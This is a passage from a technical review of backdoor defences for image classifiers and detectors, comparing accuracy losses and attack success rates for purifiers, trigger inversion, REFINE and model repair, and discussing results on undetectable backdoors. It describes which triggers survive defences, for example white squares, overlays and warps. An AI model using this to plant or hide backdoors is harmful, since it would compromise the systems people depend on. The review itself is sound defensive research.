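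To test the effect, they recoloured ImageNet photographs to match the colour styles of 20 other images. A classifier that has learned a cat's shape and texture might still recognise a cat in an unusual colour if the purifier doesn't disturb those features. With three diffusion purifiers, recolouring lowered accuracy about twice as much as it did with MAEP.

Recolouring probably makes some photographs harder to classify even without a purifier, but that should affect all the purifiers about equally, so the extra loss seems to come from the diffusion models. This is the closest evidence that purification lowers accuracy more on unusual members of a class, though an artificially tinted cat isn't the same as a naturally rare breed.

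Another of their experiments complicates the explanation. They applied DiffPure to CIFAR-100 with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, to which most of the classes should have been unfamiliar. Accuracy on clean images was 81.0%, almost the same as with no purifier and far above the 62.0% that DiffPure reached with a model trained on CIFAR-100. DiffPure also preserved accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 94.5%, when it used a model trained on CIFAR-100.

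The mismatched models gave weaker protection instead. Accuracy on attacked CIFAR-100 images fell from 61.2% with the matching model to 40.0% with the mismatched one, and on CIFAR-10 it fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. The mismatched models may have changed the images less, which would explain both the high accuracy on clean images and the weaker protection, but the settings may also have differed. At the least, unfamiliar training data doesn't always reduce accuracy on benign images, and such tests need to report accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

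Training the restorer on broad data may not be enough to preserve accuracy either. In *CLIPure* (2025), which also concerns adversarial noise, accuracy on clean ImageNet images was 71.2% when DiffPure used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, but only 31.2% when it used the image decoder from DALL-E 2, a general-purpose image generator. The two tests used different classifiers, but their accuracies without a defence, 76.5% and 74.9%, were too similar to explain the gap. *CLIPure* suggests that the decoder generates poorer images, so the lower accuracy may be due more to image quality than to how well the restorer knows particular classes.

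### Resolution can reverse the pattern

Comparisons between CIFAR-10 and larger photographs are weak evidence about fine-grained classes, because resolution changes the effect of each defence. In Yu and colleagues' tests with a patch trigger, the loss of accuracy changed as follows between CIFAR-10 and Imagenette.

| Defence | Points lost on CIFAR-10 | Points lost on Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| BDMAE | 1.4 | 5.1 |
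| ZIP | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| ShrinkPad | 30.4 | 12.8 |

Both datasets have ten classes that are easy to tell apart, but Imagenette's images are eight times as wide. A filter or border of fixed width therefore affects a smaller share of each image, which would explain why ZIP and ShrinkPad lose less accuracy on Imagenette.

BDMAE divides every image into a 14 × 14 grid, whatever the image's size. In a CIFAR-10 image, each cell is about 2.3 pixels wide, so the autoencoder can fill it in from the neighbouring pixels with little error. In an image 224 pixels wide, each cell is 16 pixels wide and can contain a whole eye or beak.

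Detailed photographs are also harder to restore accurately, which makes benign areas look more suspicious. *Mask and Restore* reports this for both ImageNet and VGGFace2. To limit this effect, BDMAE raises its thresholds until no more than a quarter of the image counts as suspicious.

Even the direction of the change can differ between papers. *Beyond Small Patches* found that ZIP's average accuracy loss was 11.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 20.1 on a dataset it calls ImageNet-10, which has the same number of images as Imagenette and appears to be the same collection. The two papers used different classifiers and perhaps different settings for ZIP, so we can't attribute either result to the dataset alone.

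Researchers could isolate the effect of similar classes by scoring the same predictions twice. On OxfordPets, they would first check whether each prediction names the right breed, then whether it names any breed of the right species. If ZIP mostly causes confusion between similar breeds, accuracy by breed would fall by the same 5.8 points, but accuracy by species would hardly change. The same test would work on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes belong to 20 broader groups.

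To test the effect of variety, researchers would need labels for the sub-types within a class, such as coat colours within a breed. They could then check whether accuracy falls most for the sub-types that are rarest in the restorer's training data.

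## Can a defence avoid the trade-off?

A defence can lose much less accuracy than blurring or adding noise to every image does, but only if the defender has something that a strict black-box defender lacks, such as a reliable way to find triggers, plenty of images like the training data, or the model's weights. Without such an advantage, the defence will miss triggers, raise false alarms or cause errors on benign images.

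### A separate repair for each kind of trigger

BDFirewall, which Li and colleagues designed for users of online models, targets patches, overlays and faint triggers in three stages. In the first, one network marks pixels that don't fit their surroundings and another fills them in. In the second, a network treats the ordinary picture as noise and removes it, which leaves an estimate of the overlay that BDFirewall then subtracts from the image. In the third, BDFirewall adds light noise over 20 steps and removes it with a diffusion model, as SampDetox does.

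BDFirewall never queries the classifier. Li and colleagues trained its networks on clean images with artificial triggers added. They used random patches for the patch stage and overlays of 10% to 40% strength for the overlay stage.

BDFirewall lowered accuracy on benign CIFAR-10 images from 92.0% to 87.7%, averaged over eleven attacks, and the attack success rate was 2.5%. Accuracy fell by 8.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 on Imagenette. In the same CIFAR-10 test, accuracy after SampDetox was 85.9%, so treating triggers by type saved less than 2 points. It improved security much more. An attack that uses an apple logo as its trigger succeeded 73% of the time after SampDetox and 2% after BDFirewall.

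Accuracy still falls because every benign image passes through all three stages, including the noise. Li and colleagues switched stages on and off for triggered images, which gives an idea of how much the defender's ignorance lowers accuracy. These are their results for a CIFAR-10 network with a patch backdoor and a base accuracy of 91.3%.

| Stages in use | Patch images given their true label (PA) | ASR |
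|---|---|---|
| Patch | 90.7% | 0.9% |
| Patch and overlay | 87.0% | 1.7% |
| Patch, overlay and noise | 84.7% | 2.4% |

By stopping after the patch stage, a defender could classify 6 percentage points more of these images correctly, but this is safe only if the defender knows that the trigger is a patch. An overlay attack still succeeded 99% of the time after the patch stage alone.

The order of the stages matters too. The network that finds patches relies on their sharp edges, which the diffusion model smooths. When the noise stage came first, PA for the patch attack fell to between 60% and 63%.

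BDFirewall also depends on having suitable training images. When Li and colleagues trained its networks on CIFAR-100 and used them to protect CIFAR-10 classifiers, average accuracy on benign images fell by another 5.3 points, bringing the total loss to 9.6 points.

The defence failed against a backdoor triggered by green cars. The colour is part of the car, so nothing in the picture looks out of place. Li and colleagues consider such attacks a narrow class, because the attacker needs a natural subgroup of images to poison and can't add the trigger to arbitrary images.

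### Testing regions before removing them

TRIM, the defence in *Beyond Small Patches*, is meant to leave benign images unchanged by checking whether each region affects the prediction. A general-purpose segmentation model divides the image into regions. TRIM skips those that cover more than a quarter of the image, repaints the others one at a time, and runs the classifier on each altered image. If the label changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. It then repaints all the suspicious regions of the original image together and uses the classifier's label for the result.

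Averaged over five attacks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on benign images fell from 91.9% to 85.8% and ASR from 97.9% to 3.8%. On ImageNet-10, accuracy fell from 81.6% to 76.8% and ASR from 78.5% to 5.1%. (One of the ImageNet-10 attacks hardly worked even without a defence, which lowers the starting average.)

One of the five attacks, "Blended", usually overlays its trigger on the whole picture, and a region-based defence should struggle to remove that. But the paper describes the triggers in this comparison as 3 × 3 pixels. If that size applies to Blended too, its trigger was a faint patch, and the attack's low ASR of about 6% on both datasets is weak evidence that TRIM can remove full-image overlays.

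The paper also tested more complicated triggers and reported false positive rates for them.

| Trigger | Dataset | Accuracy lost, in points | False positive rate | ASR after TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate patches | CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 5.2% | 3.5% |
| One trigger split into scattered parts | CIFAR-10 | 1.9 | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| A different pattern for each image | CIFAR-10 | 4.5 | 5.1% | 16.3% |
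| A natural-looking object | ImageNet-10 | 5.4 | 6.2% | 5.1% |

The loss of accuracy is close to the false positive rate in each row, probably because of how TRIM chooses regions. It marks a region only if repainting it changes the label. If the image is benign and the original label was right, the new label must be wrong, and the final repainting will usually produce the same kind of error. Almost every false alarm on a correctly classified image therefore costs a correct answer. (For the two patches, the loss slightly exceeds the false positive rate, so the two figures may not count the same images.)

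The test can also miss triggers. If an image carries two patches and each is strong enough to set the label on its own, repainting either one leaves the label unchanged, and TRIM finds neither. The ASR of 3.5% suggests this seldom happened with the pair of patches in the experiment, but the researchers warn that the result may not hold for other combinations.

The size limit is another compromise. When the researchers limited TRIM to regions covering at most 10% of the image, ASR on CIFAR-10 was 7.5%. It fell to about 2% with a limit of 20% or 30%, then rose to 8.5% with no limit. The share of benign images with visible damage rose steadily, from 2.3% at the smallest limit to 5.0% with none. The researchers chose 25% after seeing these results and kept it for all their other tests, but a defender facing an unknown trigger can't measure ASR to check that choice.

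To save time, TRIM stores a numerical description of each region it tests and reuses the result for similar regions. After 1,000 images, only about 10% of regions in CIFAR-10 images and 28% in ImageNet-10 images still needed repainting. But if TRIM wrongly marks a car's wheel as a trigger, it may remove similar wheels from later images without testing them.

### Voting across damaged copies

*ODPure* protects object detectors by damaging copies of an image and keeping the detections that recur. It makes 45 copies by applying 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise, fog and JPEG compression, at three strengths each. A diffusion model restores each copy, and the detector draws labelled boxes on it. ODPure groups boxes that have the same label and nearly the same position, discards groups below a minimum size, set to 10, and keeps the most confident box from each remaining group.

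The method assumes that real objects survive most kinds of damage, while a trigger survives some and fails under others. In the paper's tests, defocus blur greatly weakened a chequerboard trigger, but changing the contrast hardly affected it.

The attack success rate after ODPure depended on what the backdoor did. It was 0% for attacks that create a false object, 1.5% to 17.4% for attacks that make the detector mislabel objects, and 18.9% to 28.0% for attacks that make objects disappear.

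The paper doesn't clearly report how much ODPure lowers scores on benign images. Its main scores after the defence appear to come from triggered images, since the matching scores before the defence fall as low as 0.4%. These defended scores ranged from 2.7 points below to 4.7 points above the same detectors' scores on clean images. Benign images should be no harder than triggered ones, so ODPure probably lowers the score on them only slightly. In the one direct comparison with ZIP, ODPure scored 52.0% with an ASR of 1.5%, while ZIP scored 30.6% with an ASR of 2.8%.

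Voting accounts for part of this. On one dataset, choosing one of the 45 restored copies at random gave a score of 69.1% and an ASR of 47.7%, while voting gave 76.7% and 20.8%. An edge that is hidden in the blurred copy may survive in the foggy one, so the 45 copies together can hold more evidence about the objects than any single copy. This is compatible with the data-processing inequality, which implies that the copies together can't hold more information than the original image.

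ODPure still has drawbacks, because it is slow and less effective against triggers that survive most kinds of damage. It takes about 15 seconds per image on one graphics processor, which is too slow for a moving car. With a plain white square as the trigger, the attack success rate after the defence was between 24% and 73%. In one of these tests, the detector's score was also 8.8 points below its score on clean images. With a Poké Ball sticker, which the diffusion model might restore as a real object, the attack success rate was between 7% and 46%.

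### Working out the trigger first

Trigger inversion is an attempt to reconstruct the trigger from the model. A simple version searches for a small change that makes the model give many different images the same label. If the search finds the real trigger, the defender has information that ordinary sanitisation lacks, and can add the trigger to clean images and train a network to remove it.

BTI-DBF, a defence from 2024, first identifies the internal features the model uses for ordinary classification. It then trains a generator to alter images so that these features stay nearly the same while the others change as much as possible. The alterations should resemble the trigger, and a second network learns to undo them.

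Chen and colleagues tested BTI-DBF in their *REFINE* paper. Each cell gives accuracy on benign images before and after the defence, then the attack success rate (ASR) after the defence.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 50 classes |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 91.2% → 89.1%, ASR 5.6% | 65.4% → 64.3%, ASR 6.2% |
| Blended (overlay) | 91.0% → 87.4%, ASR 61.5% | 66.2% → 65.4%, ASR 97.7% |
| WaNet (warp) | 91.2% → 88.6%, ASR 4.4% | 67.1% → 65.6%, ASR 92.2% |
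| Label-consistent (patch) | 92.1% → 89.5%, ASR 88.9% | 67.4% → 66.0%, ASR 73.8% |

For BadNets, BTI-DBF recovered the patch well and removed it while lowering benign accuracy by 1 or 2 points. For Blended, the recovered pattern looked different from the real overlay, and most triggered images were still classified as the attacker's label. Factors other than the trigger's appearance also matter, because the label-consistent attack used the same patch as BadNets and still succeeded 88.9% of the time on CIFAR-10.

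Removing the wrong trigger can also lower accuracy on benign images. Chen and colleagues trained networks to remove the triggers recovered by two other methods, Neural Cleanse and UNICORN. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by as much as 20 points with Neural Cleanse and 23 with UNICORN. The researchers explain that inversion often finds "pseudo-triggers", patterns that fool the model even though no attacker planted them. Training a network to remove such a pattern may damage useful features and leave the real trigger in place.

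Pseudo-triggers seem to be common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data. One example is a small patch that works as a trigger on an ordinary VGG-16 network. A defender could therefore recover a working trigger from a model that nobody has attacked, and lose accuracy by removing it.

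### Changing what the labels mean

Chen and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the requirement that the classifier still label a sanitised picture of a cat as a cat. Their defence, REFINE, removes this requirement.

The defender first shuffles the labels so that each classifier output stands for a class other than its original one. In the paper's example, the output "airplane" means "cat" and the output "cat" means "ship". The defender then trains a U-Net, a type of neural network, to alter images so that the unchanged classifier gives the right answer under the new meanings. The U-Net must turn a picture of a cat, for example, into an image that the classifier labels "airplane". A person would not recognise anything in the altered pictures.

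The backdoored classifier labels a set of benign images, and these labels become the training targets, so the defender doesn't need labelled images. A second term in the training objective makes altered images of the same class resemble each other and keeps those of different classes distinct.

Averaged over seven attacks, accuracy on benign images fell from 91.9% to 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.5% to 66.5% on the ImageNet subset. The attack success rate was at most 2.7% in every test. Accuracy on ImageNet rose for only three of the seven networks, although the paper's text describes it as improving. For the PhysicalBA network, it fell from 71.6% to 67.1%.

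Training the U-Net without shuffled labels gave very different results on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Accuracy without shuffling | Accuracy with shuffling | ASR without shuffling | ASR with shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.2% | 90.9% | 70.8% | 0.7% |
| Blended | 90.6% | 90.7% | 75.3% | 0.5% |
| WaNet | 91.0% | 90.5% | 99.5% | 0.9% |
| PhysicalBA | 92.9% | 90.9% | 1.6% | 1.4% |

Without shuffling, a U-Net can do well in training by returning benign images almost unchanged, but it then leaves triggers almost unchanged too. Shuffling prevents this because an unchanged image of a cat would be classified as "ship".

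But shuffling also changes what ASR measures. Suppose the attacker's target is "airplane" and a trigger survives the U-Net. The classifier outputs "airplane", which REFINE converts to "cat". The image is mislabelled, but the attack counts as a failure because the label isn't the attacker's target. Shuffling therefore lowers ASR even when triggers survive, so the fall from 70.8% to 0.7% may overstate how many triggers REFINE removes.

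PA would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report it. Some other evidence suggests that REFINE removes the patch. In plots of the classifier's features, triggered images from one class are mixed in with benign ones after the alteration, and the altered images look nearly the same with or without a trigger. Measuring PA would show whether this also holds for overlays, warps and rotations.

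### How much data REFINE needs

REFINE's main results rely on a large supply of unlabelled images like those in the training set. Chen and colleagues measured the following accuracies with fewer images, using CIFAR-10 networks with a patch backdoor.

| Share of the training images available | Base accuracy | Accuracy with REFINE |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92.3% | 91.2% |
| 60% | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| 20% | 92.3% | 83.9% |
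| 10% | 91.2% | 78.0% |

With 10% of the data, or 5,000 images, accuracy fell by 13 points, more than with many simpler defences. The attack success rate stayed below 3%. Images from another source were a fairly good substitute. When the U-Net was trained on CINIC-10, which has the same classes as CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

A defender with this much data may find it simpler to replace the classifier with a copy. To use REFINE when the classifier's weights were hidden, Chen and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the classifier's confidence scores on unlabelled images. They needed this copy only to train the U-Net, but the backdoor hardly worked on it for six of the seven attacks, even without REFINE. ASR was at most 4.3% for those six and 99.8% for the seventh, the warp attack. Across the six networks, copying lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on average, while applying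 REFINE to the originals lowered it by 3.2 points. Using the copies would therefore have preserved more accuracy, but the defender would still have needed some protection against warps.

### What REFINE's theorem establishes

Chen and colleagues justify shuffling with their theorem that a transformation changes a network's predictions by at most 2α√K · W₁(μ, μ̃) on average, where W₁ measures how far the distribution of features moves. They argue that shuffled labels let the features move a long way without lowering accuracy.

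The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it can't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. Raising the limit also doesn't guarantee that predictions on triggered images will change.

The theorem is also false as stated. Suppose a sanitiser replaces every image with another drawn at random from the same distribution. The features then have the same distribution before and after, so W₁ is zero. The factor α is 1, because the new image doesn't depend on the old one. According to the theorem, no prediction can change, but with ten equally common classes and an accurate classifier, about nine in ten predictions would change. The proof treats two classes as fixed when they depend on which pair of images is being compared.

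The bound can be repaired by replacing W₁ with the average distance that each image's own features move. It then implies that an image whose features hardly move keeps nearly the same prediction, but it doesn't imply that a defence has to move the features of benign images.

### Repairing the model

A defender who has the model's weights can remove the backdoor from the model instead of sanitising the inputs. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent method, LMR, which needs only a small set of clean labelled images.

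LMR first looks for the attacker's target class by training a copy of the model to give wrong answers on clean images until its accuracy is close to random guessing. This suppresses ordinary features more than the backdoor, so the damaged copy tends to favour the target class.

It then adjusts the original model to make that class harder to reach. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and chooses the class with the highest one. For a clean image from any class other than the suspected target c, LMR adds this penalty to the training objective:

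max(0, z_c − max_{j≠c} z_j + 3)

Here z_c is the score of the suspected class. The penalty is zero only if some other class scores at least 3 higher. A trigger then has to raise the target's score by more than before to change the label. Finally, LMR removes the connections in the model's last layer that changed most during this step, and retrains briefly to restore accuracy on the suspected class.

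Over nine attacks on CIFAR-10, average accuracy on benign images fell from 95.55% to 95.03%, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 96.80% to 0.53%. Over seven attacks on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 82.50% to 82.26% and ASR from 94.18% to 0.68%. These accuracy losses are far smaller than those of most sanitisers, and the repaired model needs no extra computation for each image.

Older repair methods lower accuracy more. In the same ImageNet tests, an early pruning method called FP lowered accuracy by 6.4 points and left an attack success rate of 11.7%. Ordinary retraining on clean data can preserve accuracy but fail to remove the backdoor. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network that contained a patch backdoor, its accuracy rose slightly, to 91.9%, but the attack still succeeded 91.7% of the time.

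LMR assumes that the backdoor has a single target class. An attack that sends each class to a different wrong class would leave LMR with no single class to push away, and Yang, Xu and colleagues don't report a test of that kind. LMR also needs the model's weights, which is a larger restriction.

Another possibility is to adapt the model to sanitised inputs. According to Chen and colleagues, DeepSweep (2021) fine-tunes the backdoored model on altered images and also alters each input before classification. The fine-tuning should reduce the distribution shift but not the information loss, and it requires access to the model's weights.

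### Can any defence recognise every trigger?

Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim that every defence needs assumptions with examples such as hats and antlers, and they don't prove a formal impossibility theorem. Their argument doesn't give a minimum amount of accuracy that a defence must lose. It does explain why each assumption leaves an opening for attackers:

- Some defences assume that poisoned images form a separate group inside the network, but an attacker can design poisoned images that mix with clean ones.
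- Others assume that the trigger is small or has a particular shape, which a hat doesn't.
- Another approach assumes that poisoned images don't help the model classify clean ones. An attacker who leaves the labels correct can violate this.
- Defences with guarantees against any attack on a limited number of images assume that common features are enough for good accuracy. Real datasets also contain many useful features that appear in only a few images.

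The last of these matters most for benign accuracy, because a defence that ignores rare features will also ignore the marking that identifies a rare breed.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on images with a certain feature when k training images contain it. The feature's strength is

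s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the improvement from adding one more example. To illustrate this, they planted a red square in 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. They prove guarantees for finding the poisoned images when the assumption holds, and a faster approximation worked against a range of standard attacks.

The result applies to cleaning a training set of images, but a sanitiser that receives one image at a time can't measure how much a feature affected training. A strong feature may also be harmless. Khaddaj and colleagues note that one more photograph of a rare dog breed can quickly improve accuracy on that breed, which makes the breed a strong feature by their definition.

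Inspecting the model may not help either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a dishonest trainer can build a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one, yet contains a backdoor that only someone with a secret key can use. The key holder can make the model give a wrong answer by changing any input slightly. No inspection method is therefore guaranteed to find every backdoor, although the proof covers specially constructed models, and the patches and overlays in the usual image tests are much easier to find.

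### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser and colleagues show that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They illustrate the idea with a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, which means that the result wraps around after n − 1, as hours do on a clock. P gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the defender picks a random number u and computes

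P(P(x + u) + P(y − u))

The two u's cancel, so the result is x + y if all three answers are right. To add 37 and 58 modulo 100, for example, the defender might pick u = 20 and ask for 37 + 20, then 58 − 20, then 57 + 38. The answer is 95, and the defender never asked for 37 + 58, so an attacker who had corrupted only the answer to that question would gain nothing.

If the errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time. The defender repeats the calculation with new random numbers and takes the most common result. With 101 repetitions, the correct sum has a majority about 99% of the time, so overall accuracy rises from 85% to about 99%. The inputs that P already got right now have a small chance of error, but more repetitions can make it negligible, so here the defence has almost no trade-off between accuracy and security. Its main drawback is the additional computation.

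Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work for several machine-learning tasks. These methods all depend on a known relationship between the right answer for one input and the right answers for random other inputs. Nobody knows of such a relationship for photographs, so the labels of a thousand random pictures can't be used to work out whether another picture shows a cat or a dog.

A defence can similarly average a classifier's answers over altered copies of an image, but those copies depend on the original. In the addition example, each question on its own is random and contains no information about x and y together. An equally random copy of a photograph would contain neither the trigger nor the object to be classified. A copy that is still useful for classification must keep some of the original picture, which may include part of the trigger. This is probably why averaging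 over slightly noisy copies hardly weakened most attacks in Pang and colleagues' tests. *ODPure* uses much stronger and more varied damage and stops many more attacks, but a plain white square often survives in enough of the copies to affect the result.
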